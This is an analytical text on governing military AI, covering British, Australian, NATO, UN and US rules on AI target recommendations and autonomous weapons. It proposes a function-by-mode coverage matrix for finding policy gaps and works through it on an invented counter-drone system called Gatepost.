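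The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies to almost all of the ministry's AI, from software that recognises objects in surveillance images to language models used in human resources. It expressly includes decision-support tools, such as programs that develop courses of action or plan logistics. It excludes public search engines, predictive text, and common office software when the output carries little risk. Whether a program counts as a weapon therefore matters much less in Britain than in the United States.

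Officials must give every use of AI an ethical risk rating, which determines who has to approve it. The armed service or other large organisation responsible can approve uses rated minor or moderate. Major ones go to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. Uses with the highest rating need approval from the ministry's Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of its most senior civil servants, or exceptionally from a minister. A low-budget program can therefore need a minister's approval because of its ethical risk, even though its budget alone would never have required it.

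Each of these organisations must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and all the major ones had done so by 2025, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* (2025). When developers hand a system over to its users, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk. If the system then behaves outside acceptable bounds, the unit must stop using it until someone at the right level has reviewed it. Britain's approach of appointing an officer in every organisation looks sensible compared with the Pentagon's understaffed central division, although these officers may also have other jobs.

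JSP 936 also relies on "meaningful human control", in almost the same words as an earlier British policy paper. The two documents therefore conflict less than they appear to in the short quotations on The Cove, the Australian Army's education site.

### A ranked target list under the British rules

JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended practice. The distinction is important for software that ranks targets for an officer.

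| Question | Answer in JSP 936 | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for the software's use? | Name the people accountable in each agreed context | Must |
| May staff give it a new job? | Re-examine how people exercise control, and who is responsible | Must |
| Can a reader tell that AI helped make the list? | Label the product | Must |
| Can the officer check a recommendation against something else? | Identify alternative sources and where they came from | Should |
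| How old may a record be? | No limit given | None |
| How many targets may one officer approve in a shift? | No limit given | None |

The second row covers the captain who has a model summarise reports on 200 sites and then asks it to rank them for attack. In Britain this change of use would require a new review of who controls the model and how, but somebody would still have to notice the change. The exclusion for office software makes it harder to notice, because an assistant that drafts minutes may be outside the policy until someone asks it about targets.

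The fourth row would have mattered most in Minab, but it is only a recommendation. A separate section requires staff to record where machine-learning data came from and to control all data that influences an AI's output. Taken literally, this requirement covers an old database entry that labels a school as a naval building. But the section is mainly about the data engineers use to train and test models, so targeting staff could easily conclude that someone else was responsible for meeting it.

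The risk ratings are also weak because officials base them on residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards are "in place and working as intended". This assumes that the human check works, though it is the safeguard most likely to fail in a fast campaign. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets, 20 of them wrong, and officers are expected to catch 90% of the errors. The rating would reflect two bad strikes. If tired officers caught only half of the errors, there would be ten bad strikes, and the rating would stay the same unless someone reassessed it.

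JSP 936 also singles out "AI in kinetic effects", but does not make clear whether the term covers a ranked list of targets. Such a list has no kinetic effect itself, though its only purpose is to help people decide what to strike. Americans have much the same argument about the term "weapon system", but less depends on the answer in Britain because the rest of the British rules apply either way.

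One drawback of the wide scope is that the policy has to stay general enough to suit both a personnel chatbot and a targeting program. The ministry declines to list which systems comply because it thinks compliance depends on how a system carries out its task, so every project has to make its own case for compliance. The toolkit for doing so is in Part 2 of *JSP 936*, which is not available to the public. Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed Part 1 in June 2026, and a summary on PulseAugur describes practical difficulties in applying it and a need for better methods of assurance.

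In its cover note, the ministry admits that the document is in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", and tells organisations that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how to comply. This is a reasonable way to introduce a large new policy, but it means that a program can breach a "must" for some time without anyone stopping it.

### Ninety seconds in an Australian headquarters

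Australia has a policy on military AI but no published standard for a commander who acts on an AI's recommendation, according to a 2026 article on The Cove. The article describes an Australian officer who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike. An ally's software has recommended the target with a confidence score of 0.94, and the ally's analysts, whom the officer has never met, spent 16 hours studying activity around it. The officer's lawyer has 30 seconds to give advice. The officer asks, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" and then improvises a procedure.

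The policy that the Australian defence department issued in March 2026 does not specify what the officer should check before authorising the strike. According to the article, it requires uses of AI to be lawful, follow values-based principles and have proportionate controls. It also commits the department to legal reviews of new weapons, means and methods of warfare.

The article is less convincing when it treats the lack of a standard in published doctrine as proof that none exists. A standard could also be in the rules of engagement, which are usually secret. The article suggests that lawyers ask whether Australian rules of engagement authorise the strike, whatever standard the ally's tool reflects, and that question assumes the rules contain an answer. The department is also still reviewing its doctrine. The article does establish that an Australian officer cannot find the standard in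 public documents, and that at least one officer who says they have "been in the room" did not know of one.

Israel's use of the Lavender system in Gaza is the author's main evidence that a force needs a written procedure. Israeli personnel reportedly approved Lavender's recommendations after about 20 seconds. The Israeli military called published figures about its targeting "baseless in fact" and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The author argues that the dispute matters little, because on either account the military could not show outsiders an adequate procedure. That is fair, but nobody could tell whether officers had followed a procedure without records of each approval.

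A matrix proposed to fill the gap would set out the standard for each combination of targeting phase, tempo and possible AI role. With five phases, three tempos and three roles, it would have 45 cells, all left blank for the department to fill in. That number is manageable, and an empty cell would be hard to overlook.

The paper also includes draft procedures that units could try now. One requires a second person to approve AI-recommended strikes above a set level of risk. Another is a list of five questions for the lawyer, who would have six seconds for each in the opening scenario. That may be enough time to confirm that the rules of engagement permit the strike, but it is too short to establish whether evidence other than the AI's shows that the target is lawful. Someone has to establish that before the lawyer's review begins.

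### What NATO's principles bind members to do

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. It revised its AI strategy in 2024. The principles apply to AI in general, so they cover decision aids. Under the responsibility principle, as The Cove quotes it, members are to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which is about as precise as the American wording.

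The principles are political commitments, and no NATO body can punish a member for ignoring them. Each member's forces must follow its own laws and orders and the treaties it has joined, which vary between members. Britain, for example, is a party to Additional Protocol I, but the United States is not. A NATO review board has been working on a certification standard for responsible AI, which could give the principles more effect if members required their suppliers to meet it.

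### The UN text

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and makes decisions by consensus. The Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that the parties agreed in September 2026 on the basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons and their use. They had spent three years on a draft without settling whether it would become a treaty.

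The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft as of that December, excludes decision aids from its definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. It defines such a system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. Target-nominating software identifies and ranks targets, but an officer then approves each one, which is an intervention even if it takes two seconds. If engineers connected the software directly to launchers and nobody approved the targets, the combination would meet the definition. The US directive classifies each of these arrangements the same way as the draft does.

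The draft definition handles some weapons better than the directive does. An unarmed drone that assigns targets to armed ones would form a functionally integrated combination with them, even if different offices bought the parts. The definition also depends on what a system *can* do, so a force could not avoid it by promising never to use a drone's autonomous mode. A system stays within the definition even when an operator sets the parameters of a target, so a swarm that hunts down the scattered tanks of a formation would probably be covered.

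The draft would have states limit an autonomous weapon's types of target and the duration, area and number of its engagements. It would also have them reduce automation bias, but only for autonomous weapons. Officers working from ranked lists are probably the most exposed to that bias, and the draft does not cover them.

The group changed the text again before adopting it. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version kept a definition and the need for human control and judgment but dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on changes that weakened widely supported provisions.

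The July draft had already dropped another safeguard, which restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The ICRC objected to this in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), giving the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. Under the restriction it wants, munitions over a supply route could attack tanks, but not civilian lorries that the enemy had borrowed to move fuel. The ICRC also proposed adding a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

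The parties also disagree about what they agreed to. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?" Türkiye said in a United Nations transcript that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Russia took a similar position at a preparatory meeting the following week, supporting human control but wanting each state to decide what form it takes (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, transcript). On that reading, every country at the meeting could keep its present rules.

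### After the November conference

The review conference ended on November 21 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations. Before the conference, 70 parties, about 55% of the total, supported negotiating a treaty, but under the consensus rule a single objection can block one. The word "elaborate" is ambiguous, so delegates could spend two more years arguing about whether they are drafting a treaty or only discussing one.

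The UN text is not binding, so it closes no policy gap for now. Governments could already copy the text's definition into national policy, however, and the Pentagon could do so in its overdue update of Directive 3000.09.

The US and Chinese leaders also discussed military AI in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

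### One system, two allies

Suppose an American headquarters shares software that nominates targets with British staff. The supplier then installs a new model, in line with the Pentagon's goal of fielding models within 30 days of their public release. Directive 3000.09 does not apply because the software is not a weapon system, so the American staff may use the new model as soon as their own command approves.

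JSP 936 allows British staff to use another country's AI only if their Responsible AI Senior Officer, or a delegate, is satisfied that it meets British policy. A change that materially alters the software's output and its risks requires a new assessment. Britain also applies its own legal and ethical framework to the AI it uses abroad, so the British staff cannot simply adopt the American standard. On Monday night, nobody in the British chain has assessed the new model.

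If the software ranks a missile launcher as the top target and the duty officer has 90 seconds to decide, an American officer could approve the strike, but a British officer could be breaking British policy by relying on the recommendation. JSP 936 does not explain what the British officer should do about a launcher that may fire in the meantime.

The officer could pass the decision to an American colleague. That works if an American aircraft will carry out the strike, but if the aircraft is British, Britain is still acting on the output of a model it has not accepted. The officer could also ignore the ranking and look at live video of the launcher. This is probably the best option when video exists, because the officer can then base the decision on evidence they can judge, although the software still determined where the camera pointed.

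The allies could also have avoided the problem on Monday by keeping the old model running until both had accepted the new one. But each update would then have to wait for the slower ally, and with ten allies the software might never be up to date. Running both versions side by side would spare the Americans the wait but produce two conflicting target lists.

Neither government can waive the other's rules, so the coalition's orders have to set out the chosen arrangement before the software goes into use. The orders should list the model versions that each country has accepted and require the screen to show which version is running. They should also state whether an officer whose country has not accepted that version may approve a target on other evidence, and who takes over if there is no other evidence.

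## How to map a system's functions against existing policy

The two allies with different versions of the targeting software could each have followed their own rules and still left the duty officer without an instruction. To find such a gap in advance, an analyst has to compare the system with every document that governs it. A coverage matrix is a table for this comparison, in which each cell combines one function of the system, one mode of use and one question that policy must answer. The analyst enters the clause that answers the question, or records that there is none.

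Most of the techniques are established practice. Engineers break systems into functions and trace requirements through them, safety analysts rank hazards by severity and probability, and social scientists measure how closely independent coders agree. This reference adds the five questions, the test for a good answer and the way the steps fit together. No armed force is known to have used the method in this form, and nobody has measured whether it finds more gaps than an experienced staff officer would by reading the manuals.

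### Building the table

1. Break the system into functions.
2. List its modes and the conditions in which people will use it.
3. Collect every document in force.
4. Ask five questions of each function in each mode.
5. Enter the exact clause that answers each question.
6. Code every empty or doubtful cell by kind of gap.

The table starts with functions because a machine is rarely autonomous in everything it does. Kuptel and Williams (2014), in *Autonomy in Defence Systems*, advised policymakers to be very careful with phrases like "autonomous system" and to look at the kind of decision the machine takes over. A function needs its own row whenever a different person could make the decision or a different rule could apply. Starting an attack, breaking it off, and changing mode are therefore separate functions. A loitering munition over a supply route might have eight functions: fly to the area,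 search, classify vehicles, select a target, attack, break off, report, and change mode.

The test team can supply a first list of modes, since the Department of Defense requires software testing to identify any new "operating states" of a weapon. That list describes only the machine, so the conditions of use, such as the theatre, civilian traffic and tempo, should come from the concept of operations. A short list for the munition would have four entries, one for each combination of radio link (working or lost) and location (over open desert or near a town).

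Collecting the documents takes longer than one might expect. The governance tools that Persi Paoli and Afina survey make a good checklist: strategies, ethical principles, contract terms, doctrine, standing procedures, logbooks and after-action reviews. Logbooks and reviews aren't binding, but they can show whether people follow the binding rules. According to CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, its GAMECHANGER search tool often cut research in defence documents from months to hours. CDAO planned to close it in June 2026 and move policy search to the GenAI.mil platform. A search tool can find only the documents it holds, so the analyst should also ask a unit for the binder its crews use.

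The analyst also has to establish which documents are still in force. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 left out the department's AI ethical principles (Defense One, 2026), but they still apply to AI in weapons because Directive 3000.09 incorporates them by name. The Defense One article also mentions a "long-stated preference for meaningful human control", a phrase that does not appear in the directive. Having to enter the exact clause would reveal that mismatch.

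The five questions are the same for every function:

- **Who may authorise it?** The answer should name a rank or post, and state whether that person may delegate the authority.
- **Within what limits?** These include the area, the duration, the kinds of target and anything that ends the permission early.
- **On what test evidence?** The answer should identify the software version, the test conditions and the result required.
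- **Who supervises it and can stop it?** That person needs information, a means of stopping the function and enough time to use it.
- **What is recorded, and who answers for the result?** The answer should cover which data the unit keeps, for how long, and which officer is accountable.

These questions also work for decision aids. For software that ranks targets, the limits would include the maximum age of a record and the number of targets one officer may approve in a shift. Another analyst might add a separate question about data, given how much an old database entry mattered in Minab.

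### When a clause counts as an answer

Let *F* be the set of functions, *C* the set of modes and conditions, and *Q* the set of questions. With bars meaning "the number of items in", the size of the matrix is:

number of cells = |*F*| × |*C*| × |*Q*|

The munition has 8 × 4 × 5 = 160 cells. The set of gaps, *G*, is then:

*G* = all cells (*f*, *c*, *q*) for which no clause in force gives a binding, clear and applied answer

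Whether a cell is clear depends on all the clauses that apply to it, taken together. If one order lets a battalion commander launch the munition and another reserves that decision for a general, the cell is a gap even though each order is clear by itself. Adding a rule can therefore create a gap if the rule conflicts with an existing one.

The table below shows five of the 160 cells, filled in using only the directive. The function is selecting a target, and the munition has lost its link near a town.

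| Question | Closest clause | What the clause settles | Provisional code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may authorise it? | 1.2.b | Whoever authorises use must take "appropriate care" and follow the rules of engagement | Silence, unless those rules name someone |
| Within what limits? | 1.2.a(1)(b) | The weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended | Vague until an order gives figures |
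| On what test evidence? | 4.1.d(3)(a) | Tests must assess performance in realistic conditions | Vague until a test plan covers lost links |
| Who can stop it? | 1.2.a(3)(c) | Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off | Assumes that an operator can reach the weapon |
| What is recorded, and who answers? | 2.5.c and 1.2.f(1) | The testing office sets standards for data; personnel remain responsible for AI | Silence on which officer answers |

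These five doubtful cells may not be gaps, because the directive leaves much of the detail to other documents. The analyst has to find each document the directive calls for and enter the relevant clause from it. If nobody wrote that document, the analyst codes the cell as "silence", no matter how many higher documents call for it.

A clause that leaves the matter to a commander can be a complete answer, but only if it names the commander and that commander has the time and information to decide. A method that rejected all such clauses would treat all military discretion as a defect.

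It is hard to judge whether people will apply a rule before fielding, because nobody has used the system yet. The analyst can look at how units treat the same rule with similar equipment, and check whether the people and tools the rule depends on exist. For example, an order that a safety officer must review each target list has little effect if the post is vacant. If a weapon is exempt from senior review, the analyst can also ask to see the written records of that decision, one from before formal development and one from before fielding.

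The analyst should give each cell that fails every code that applies, since fixing one fault may leave the others. There are six codes: silence, exclusion from scope, vagueness, conflict, an outdated assumption, and a rule that people do not apply. Cells whose answer may be in a document the analyst has no clearance to read are marked "not seen" instead. Outsiders will need this mark often, especially for rules of engagement, and should not count those cells as gaps.

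At 15 minutes a cell, mapping the munition's 160 cells would take one person a 40-hour week. But distinguishing day from night and clear weather from dust would raise the total to 640 cells. The analyst can combine two conditions in one column if the same clauses govern both and a mistake would do about the same harm in each. The analyst should record every merger, because it may stop being reasonable when the rules or the theatre change.

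### Why a coverage percentage misleads

A finished matrix can have a good answer in almost every cell and still leave a serious gap. If 159 of the munition's 160 cells have good answers, an official could report 99.4% coverage, even though the remaining cell may be the one on who can stop an attack near a town. A good rule on keeping flight logs would not make up for that gap.

The percentage is also easy to inflate. Suppose the munition has 16 gaps, for a coverage of 90%. An analyst who splits "fly to the area" into taking off, climbing, navigating and holding position adds three functions and 60 cells. Existing flight rules may already cover all 60, in which case coverage rises to 92.7%, but the same 16 gaps remain and the munition is no safer. A program office could do this without intending to mislead, since engineers tend to describe in most detail the functions they understand best,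 and those are often the ones with the most rules.

A more useful report lists the gaps, starting with the worst, and gives the number of gaps at each level of possible harm. The total number of cells can go in an appendix.

### Ranking the gaps

Two estimates determine how urgent a gap is: the worst harm that could plausibly follow from leaving the question open, and how often the question will come up. The second is simple arithmetic if someone can supply the inputs:

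expected occasions = number of uses × chance per use that the question arises

Suppose a force launches 200 munitions a month and one in ten loses its link. Each month, 20 munitions will then be in the air without anyone having decided whether they may attack. If only one in 1,000 lost its link, this would still happen about once every five months.

It is safer to sort gaps by possible harm first, and then by likelihood within each level of harm, than to multiply the two into a single score. Before fielding, both are mostly guesses, and one optimistic probability can push a deadly gap to the bottom of the list. Likelihood still matters a great deal, because almost any unanswered question about an armed munition could lead to a civilian death if enough else went wrong.

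The estimate of harm should not assume that a later safeguard will catch the mistake, although Britain's risk ratings do assume this. Gaps in record-keeping should also rank higher than their direct harm suggests, because without logs the force may never learn that the munition has been attacking the wrong trucks.

Gaps can be worse in combination, as poor communications and missing identification codes were for the Patriot crew in 2003. After ranking gaps one by one, the analyst should therefore check each column of the matrix, because several moderate gaps in the same mode may be a reason to forbid that mode.

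### Checking the analysis

Coding involves judgment, so two people should fill in the matrix separately and compare results only when both have finished. Simple agreement is a poor measure of how well they did. If each coder finds eight gaps among the 160 cells and none of the gaps is the same, they still agree on 144 cells, or 90%. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this purpose, corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

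κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. For the coders who found entirely different gaps, it is slightly below zero. If each coder marks 34 gaps and 24 of them are the same, they agree on those 24 cells and on the 116 that neither marked, or 87.5% of the total. Chance alone would produce about 66.5% agreement, so kappa is 0.63. Researchers often call that substantial agreement, though the label is only a convention. The 20 cells where the coders disagree are more useful than the statistic. If two trained readers draw different conclusions from the same clause, a crew probably will too, and the cell may well belong under vagueness.

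Two coders with the same background can also agree and both be wrong, so one should be a lawyer or policy specialist and the other should have operated similar equipment.

A worse weakness of the matrix is that it has no cells for a condition nobody listed, and kappa cannot reveal the omission. Two people can reduce this risk by listing conditions separately. Suppose one lists 20, the other lists 18, and 15 are on both lists. Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate animal populations and software engineers use to estimate undiscovered faults, gives a total of 20 × 18 ÷ 15 = 24. The two lists together contain 23, which suggests that about one is missing. The number missing is probably higher, because the method assumes that the lists are independent, and both people are likely to miss an obscure condition.

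A tabletop exercise tests whether the answers work under pressure. A crew talks through a scenario against the clock, using only the documents it would have in the field, and at each step an umpire asks which order permits the next action. If the crew has one minute to act and takes four to find the clause, it could not have applied the rule in time. The umpire should also cut the link or move a refugee column onto the road halfway through, because people often keep following the rule for the situation they started in.

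Lawyers, operators and testers should then review the matrix, each for different mistakes. Lawyers can tell whether a clause binds the people it is supposed to bind. Operators know whether anyone could follow it with the equipment they have. Testers can check that the evidence in a cell comes from the right software version and the right conditions, rather than from a clear-weather demonstration of an older version. None of these reviewers should report to the program manager whose schedule depends on the result.

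### Who can close a gap

The analysts cannot close gaps themselves, and neither can a crew that invents a sensible workaround. Someone with authority has to choose a remedy.

| Remedy | Who can adopt it | Where it fits best | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rule | The deputy secretary for the directive; the under secretary for policy for guidance on it; the services for standing procedures | Gaps that many units share | Slow |
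| Order | A commander with authority over the mission | A gap in one theatre or operation | May lapse when the commander leaves |
| Restriction on use | A commander above the user, or the officials who approve fielding | A gap in one mode or place | The force gives up a capability |
| Delay | The officials who approve fielding | A severe gap that no restriction removes | Troops go without the system |

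A restriction is often the quickest remedy. An order that the munition may not select or attack targets after losing its link would settle 20 of the 160 cells: five questions for each of two functions under two conditions. Testers would have to confirm that the munition obeys. The force would also lose the use of the munition wherever the enemy can jam radio links, which may be where it needs the weapon most. A commander might reasonably prefer to lift the restriction over open desert and write proper limits for that case.

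A waiver of senior review does not close any gaps, because a crew still has to know who may launch the weapon and who can stop it. An official can also accept a gap and field the system anyway. That may be the right choice in a war, but the matrix should still mark the gap as open, with the official's name and the date of the decision.

Every gap needs an office responsible for closing it. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council's *Operations in the Information Environment DOTmLPF-P Change Recommendation* (2019) has a usable format, which lists a category, a lead office and supporting organisations for each action. One doctrine action assigns two Joint Staff offices to lead the writing of procedures or a handbook, with the services and Special Operations Command in support. The entry for each policy gap should also include a deadline and an interim restriction, so that the crew has an instruction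 to follow while the offices write the policy.

The analysis needs repeating whenever one of its inputs changes:

- an update adds a function or changes how one works
- the system moves to a new theatre, gets a new task or faces new enemy countermeasures
- someone issues, cancels or waives a document that the matrix cites
- a test, exercise or near miss contradicts an entry

These triggers are deliberately more sensitive than the directive's "substantially differ" test for a new senior review, because such a review occupies several top officials, while rechecking a few cells may take an afternoon. When the department reissues Directive 3000.09, the analyst can start with every cell that cites the old text. A yearly check would catch changes that nobody reported.

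### What established methods contribute

The matrix draws most heavily on requirements traceability, in which engineers link each requirement to the part of the design that meets it and to the test that proves it. The links run both ways, so an analyst can find every cell that depends on one clause. But traceability normally starts from a list of requirements, which can't show a requirement that nobody wrote. The matrix starts from the system's functions instead, so a function that no rule covers appears as a blank row.

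Military planners use a checklist called DOTMLPF-P (doctrine, organisation, training, materiel, leadership and education, personnel, facilities, and policy) to work out how to fill a capability gap, and whether something other than new equipment would do. AcqNotes' *JCIDS Process*, a page on a reference site about defence purchasing, defines the policy part as any issue that may prevent changes in the other seven areas, which treats policy as a possible obstacle. Planners using this definition would notice a rule that forbids flying drones over a town, but not the absence of a rule on who may launch them, because a missing rule doesn't prevent any changes. The checklist is still useful for choosing remedies, such as more staff or better training where people ignore a rule.

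The Pentagon is also dismantling the process that formally included this analysis. The Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* directs the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs to begin disestablishing that process immediately, and directs the joint council, as far as the law allows, to stop validating the services' requirement documents. The services can keep using the checklist, but a policy check that relied on the old process will have to happen elsewhere, and the decision to field a system would be a natural point for it.

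System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is a method of hazard analysis that treats safety as a problem of control. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) sets out four steps. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them, model who controls what, identify control actions that would be unsafe in some context, and work out why those actions might occur. A control action can be unsafe in four ways, which are easy to apply to the munition:

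- nobody orders it to break off when a bus enters the area
- an operator orders an attack on an aid convoy
- the order to attack comes too late, after the trucks have reached a village
- the search goes on too long, after the commander's information has gone stale

Each example suggests a condition that belongs in the matrix. The handbook describes the four categories as provably complete, but an analyst can still overlook a case like the bus. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to construct scenarios, partly so that reviewers can check for missing ones.

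STPA also supports ranking gaps by worst-case harm, because analysts trace every result to the losses it could cause and keep an unsafe action on the list even if a safeguard exists. The method can also find dangers that a search for broken parts would miss. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a loss can occur even when every component in a control loop operates properly. The Patriot's shootdown of the Tornado is nearly such a case, though the aircraft's identification equipment was faulty.

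Analysts have recently begun to apply STPA to the most advanced AI models. One such analysis, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), sets the constraint that safeguards and oversight must match or exceed a deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy "at all times". A matrix that nobody updates after a new model arrives would fail that standard. STPA can show that somebody needs to be able to stop the munition, but analysts have to search the documents to find out whether a binding order gives anyone that job.

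The Pentagon's own tool for AI projects, announced in CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), comes closer to a policy check. One of its first steps, according to CDAO's *Executive Summary*, is to determine which laws, ethical frameworks and policies are relevant. According to CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, project teams then write short "statements of concern" and estimate the impact and likelihood of each. The toolkit also sorts people by whether they are responsible, accountable, supporting, consulted or informed, and these categories would work well for assigning the cells of a matrix. Under the civilian risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, organisations should also understand, manage and document their legal requirements for AI.

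*DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna, 2024) presents the toolkit as a way to show that a weapon is consistent with the ethical principles when it is reviewed under Directive 3000.09. But using the toolkit is voluntary, and CDAO says the questions in its risk guide are not "go/no-go criteria". The toolkit's first version focused on the technology and left organisational governance and operational guidance for later, while most of the matrix's questions are about those two areas. A project team could use the toolkit to identify its concerns, then the matrix to find which ones a binding rule already addresses.

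The multinational study of 2013–14 comes closest to an allied precedent. A NATO command led it, with contributions from Austria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Poland, Switzerland, Britain and the United States, and substantial help from the Netherlands. Separate teams studied definitions, law, ethics and human factors, military operations, and technology. Kuptel and Williams, who wrote the resulting guidance, found that few countries had addressed autonomy explicitly and that the United States had by far the most public policy on it.

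They list five factors for deciding how much control people should keep: the type of decision, the command relationship between human and machine, the environment, the risk if the machine decides wrongly, and the military benefit of letting it decide. The matrix reflects the first four in some form but omits military benefit. It belongs in the choice of remedy, when someone has to weigh the danger of a gap against what the force would lose by restricting or delaying the system.

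The study's legal panel concluded that existing international law applies fully to these systems and allows militaries to delegate functions to them, provided the systems can perform those functions in full compliance with the law. A great deal must still be established about each system to show that it meets this condition. The panel saw no need for a special treaty on state responsibility. The guidance also recommends that policy clearly divide responsibility for unintended harm among designers, commanders and operators, and that allies agree on a standard way to describe the level of human control.

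The study did not compare any system with the clauses that govern it. Allies could do that now by agreeing on one set of functions, conditions and questions, and each filling in its own copy of the table. A country could keep its rules secret by marking a cell as answered without showing the clause. For the shared targeting software, the British copy would contain a rule on who must accept a new model before staff rely on it, and the same cell in the American copy might be blank. The two headquarters would then know what to settle before the supplier's next update.

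## A worked example: a base-defence system that can fire automatically

Defending a base against small drones is a good first test for the coverage matrix. US forces already do it, several of the governing texts are public, and the rules have changed repeatedly since December 2025. This example applies real documents to an invented system called Gatepost.

Gatepost protects an army base in the American Southwest with radar, cameras, a radio jammer and a gun. Its software has six functions: detect objects, classify them, rank them by danger, assign the jammer or the gun to each, fire, and finally stop and assess the result. In approval mode, an operator confirms each shot. In automatic mode, Gatepost fires by itself when an attack exceeds what the crew can handle, while the operator watches and can stop it. With five questions for each function in each mode, the matrix has 6 × 2 × 5 = 60 cells.

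### The rules on shooting down drones at home

Section 130i of the U.S. Code, *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, lets the defense secretary authorise troops, civilian employees and trained contractors to track a drone, warn its operator, jam it, take control of it or destroy it with "reasonable force". The section overrides criminal laws on wiretapping, hacking and damaging aircraft that might otherwise apply. It expires at the end of 2030. It protects only a "covered facility or asset". Officials must identify each one through a risk assessment, and it must serve one of eleven listed missions, such as missile defence.

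Some important bases have lacked this status, including Luke Air Force Base in Arizona, where 75% of the world's F-35 pilots train (DefenseScoop, 2026). The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) notes that a base without this status may still defend itself against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent under the Standing Rules for the Use of Force. Gatepost's crew therefore has to know which authority it is using, because a drone that is only taking photographs may justify force under section 130i but not in self-defence.

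In December 2025 Hegseth signed a counter-drone policy for the U.S. homeland that replaced about ten older memos. It lets commanders act beyond the fence line. The Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* says the policy deliberately avoids "overly prescriptive engagement criteria". The department's *JIATF-401 Announces Updated Guidance to Counter Drone Threats in the Homeland* says commanders may judge a threat from the "totality of circumstances", and that unauthorised surveillance of a designated facility now counts as a threat (JIATF-401 is the Pentagon's counter-drone task force). The policy gave each installation commander 60 days to issue local procedures.

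A second memo, released in October 2026, speeds up approvals. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reported that officials must now treat delay as an operational risk. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days, and requests unanswered after 30 days go to the secretary's office, according to *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026). The memo does not change the rules on operational use, so Gatepost may reach the base sooner, but without new guidance for the crew on how to use it.

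Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance on November 5. The original said that a particular deputy general counsel would help coordinate a "fielding review." Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the correction removes that line and routes completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser. It is unclear whether the correction abolishes the fielding review or only the lawyer's part in it. An analyst who had cited the line in October would have to recheck the cell five weeks later.

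### Eight of the 60 cells

| Function and mode | Question | Closest public rule | Provisional code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify, automatic | On what test evidence? | Directive 3000.09: realistic tests against an enemy who adapts | Vague until a test plan lists balloons, birds and friendly drones |
| Rank, automatic | Within what limits? | None specific to ranking | Silence |
| Assign a weapon, approval | Within what limits? | Section 130i: guidance must consider injury and property damage | Vague; local procedures not seen |
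| Fire, approval | Who may authorise it? | Section 130i: personnel with protective duties whom the secretary authorises | Answered, if the base is covered |
| Fire, automatic | Who may authorise it? | Homeland policy: commander's discretion | Silence on the switch to automatic; local procedures not seen |
| Fire, automatic | Within what limits? | Directive 3000.09 exempts defence against attacks; the homeland policy also treats surveillance as a threat | Conflict |
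| Stop and assess, automatic | Who can stop it? | Directive 3000.09: an operator, before "unacceptable levels of damage occur" | Vague, because it gives no time |
| Stop and assess, automatic | What is recorded, and who answers? | Section 130i: public reports on improper shootdowns | Answered for the department; silence on the officer |

The conflict is easy to miss because each text makes sense by itself. Directive 3000.09 exempts Gatepost from senior review when an operator supervises it and it defends a staffed base against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A drone filming the runway is a threat under the homeland policy, but it is not attacking anything. A commander who let Gatepost shoot at it automatically could follow the homeland policy and still lack the senior approval that the directive requires. Approval mode avoids the problem because a person selects the target.

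Ranking matters much more in automatic mode. An operator can ignore a poor ranking, but when Gatepost fires by itself, the ranking determines whether it protects the barracks or the fuel tanks first. If no commander sets that priority, a programmer will have set it by default.

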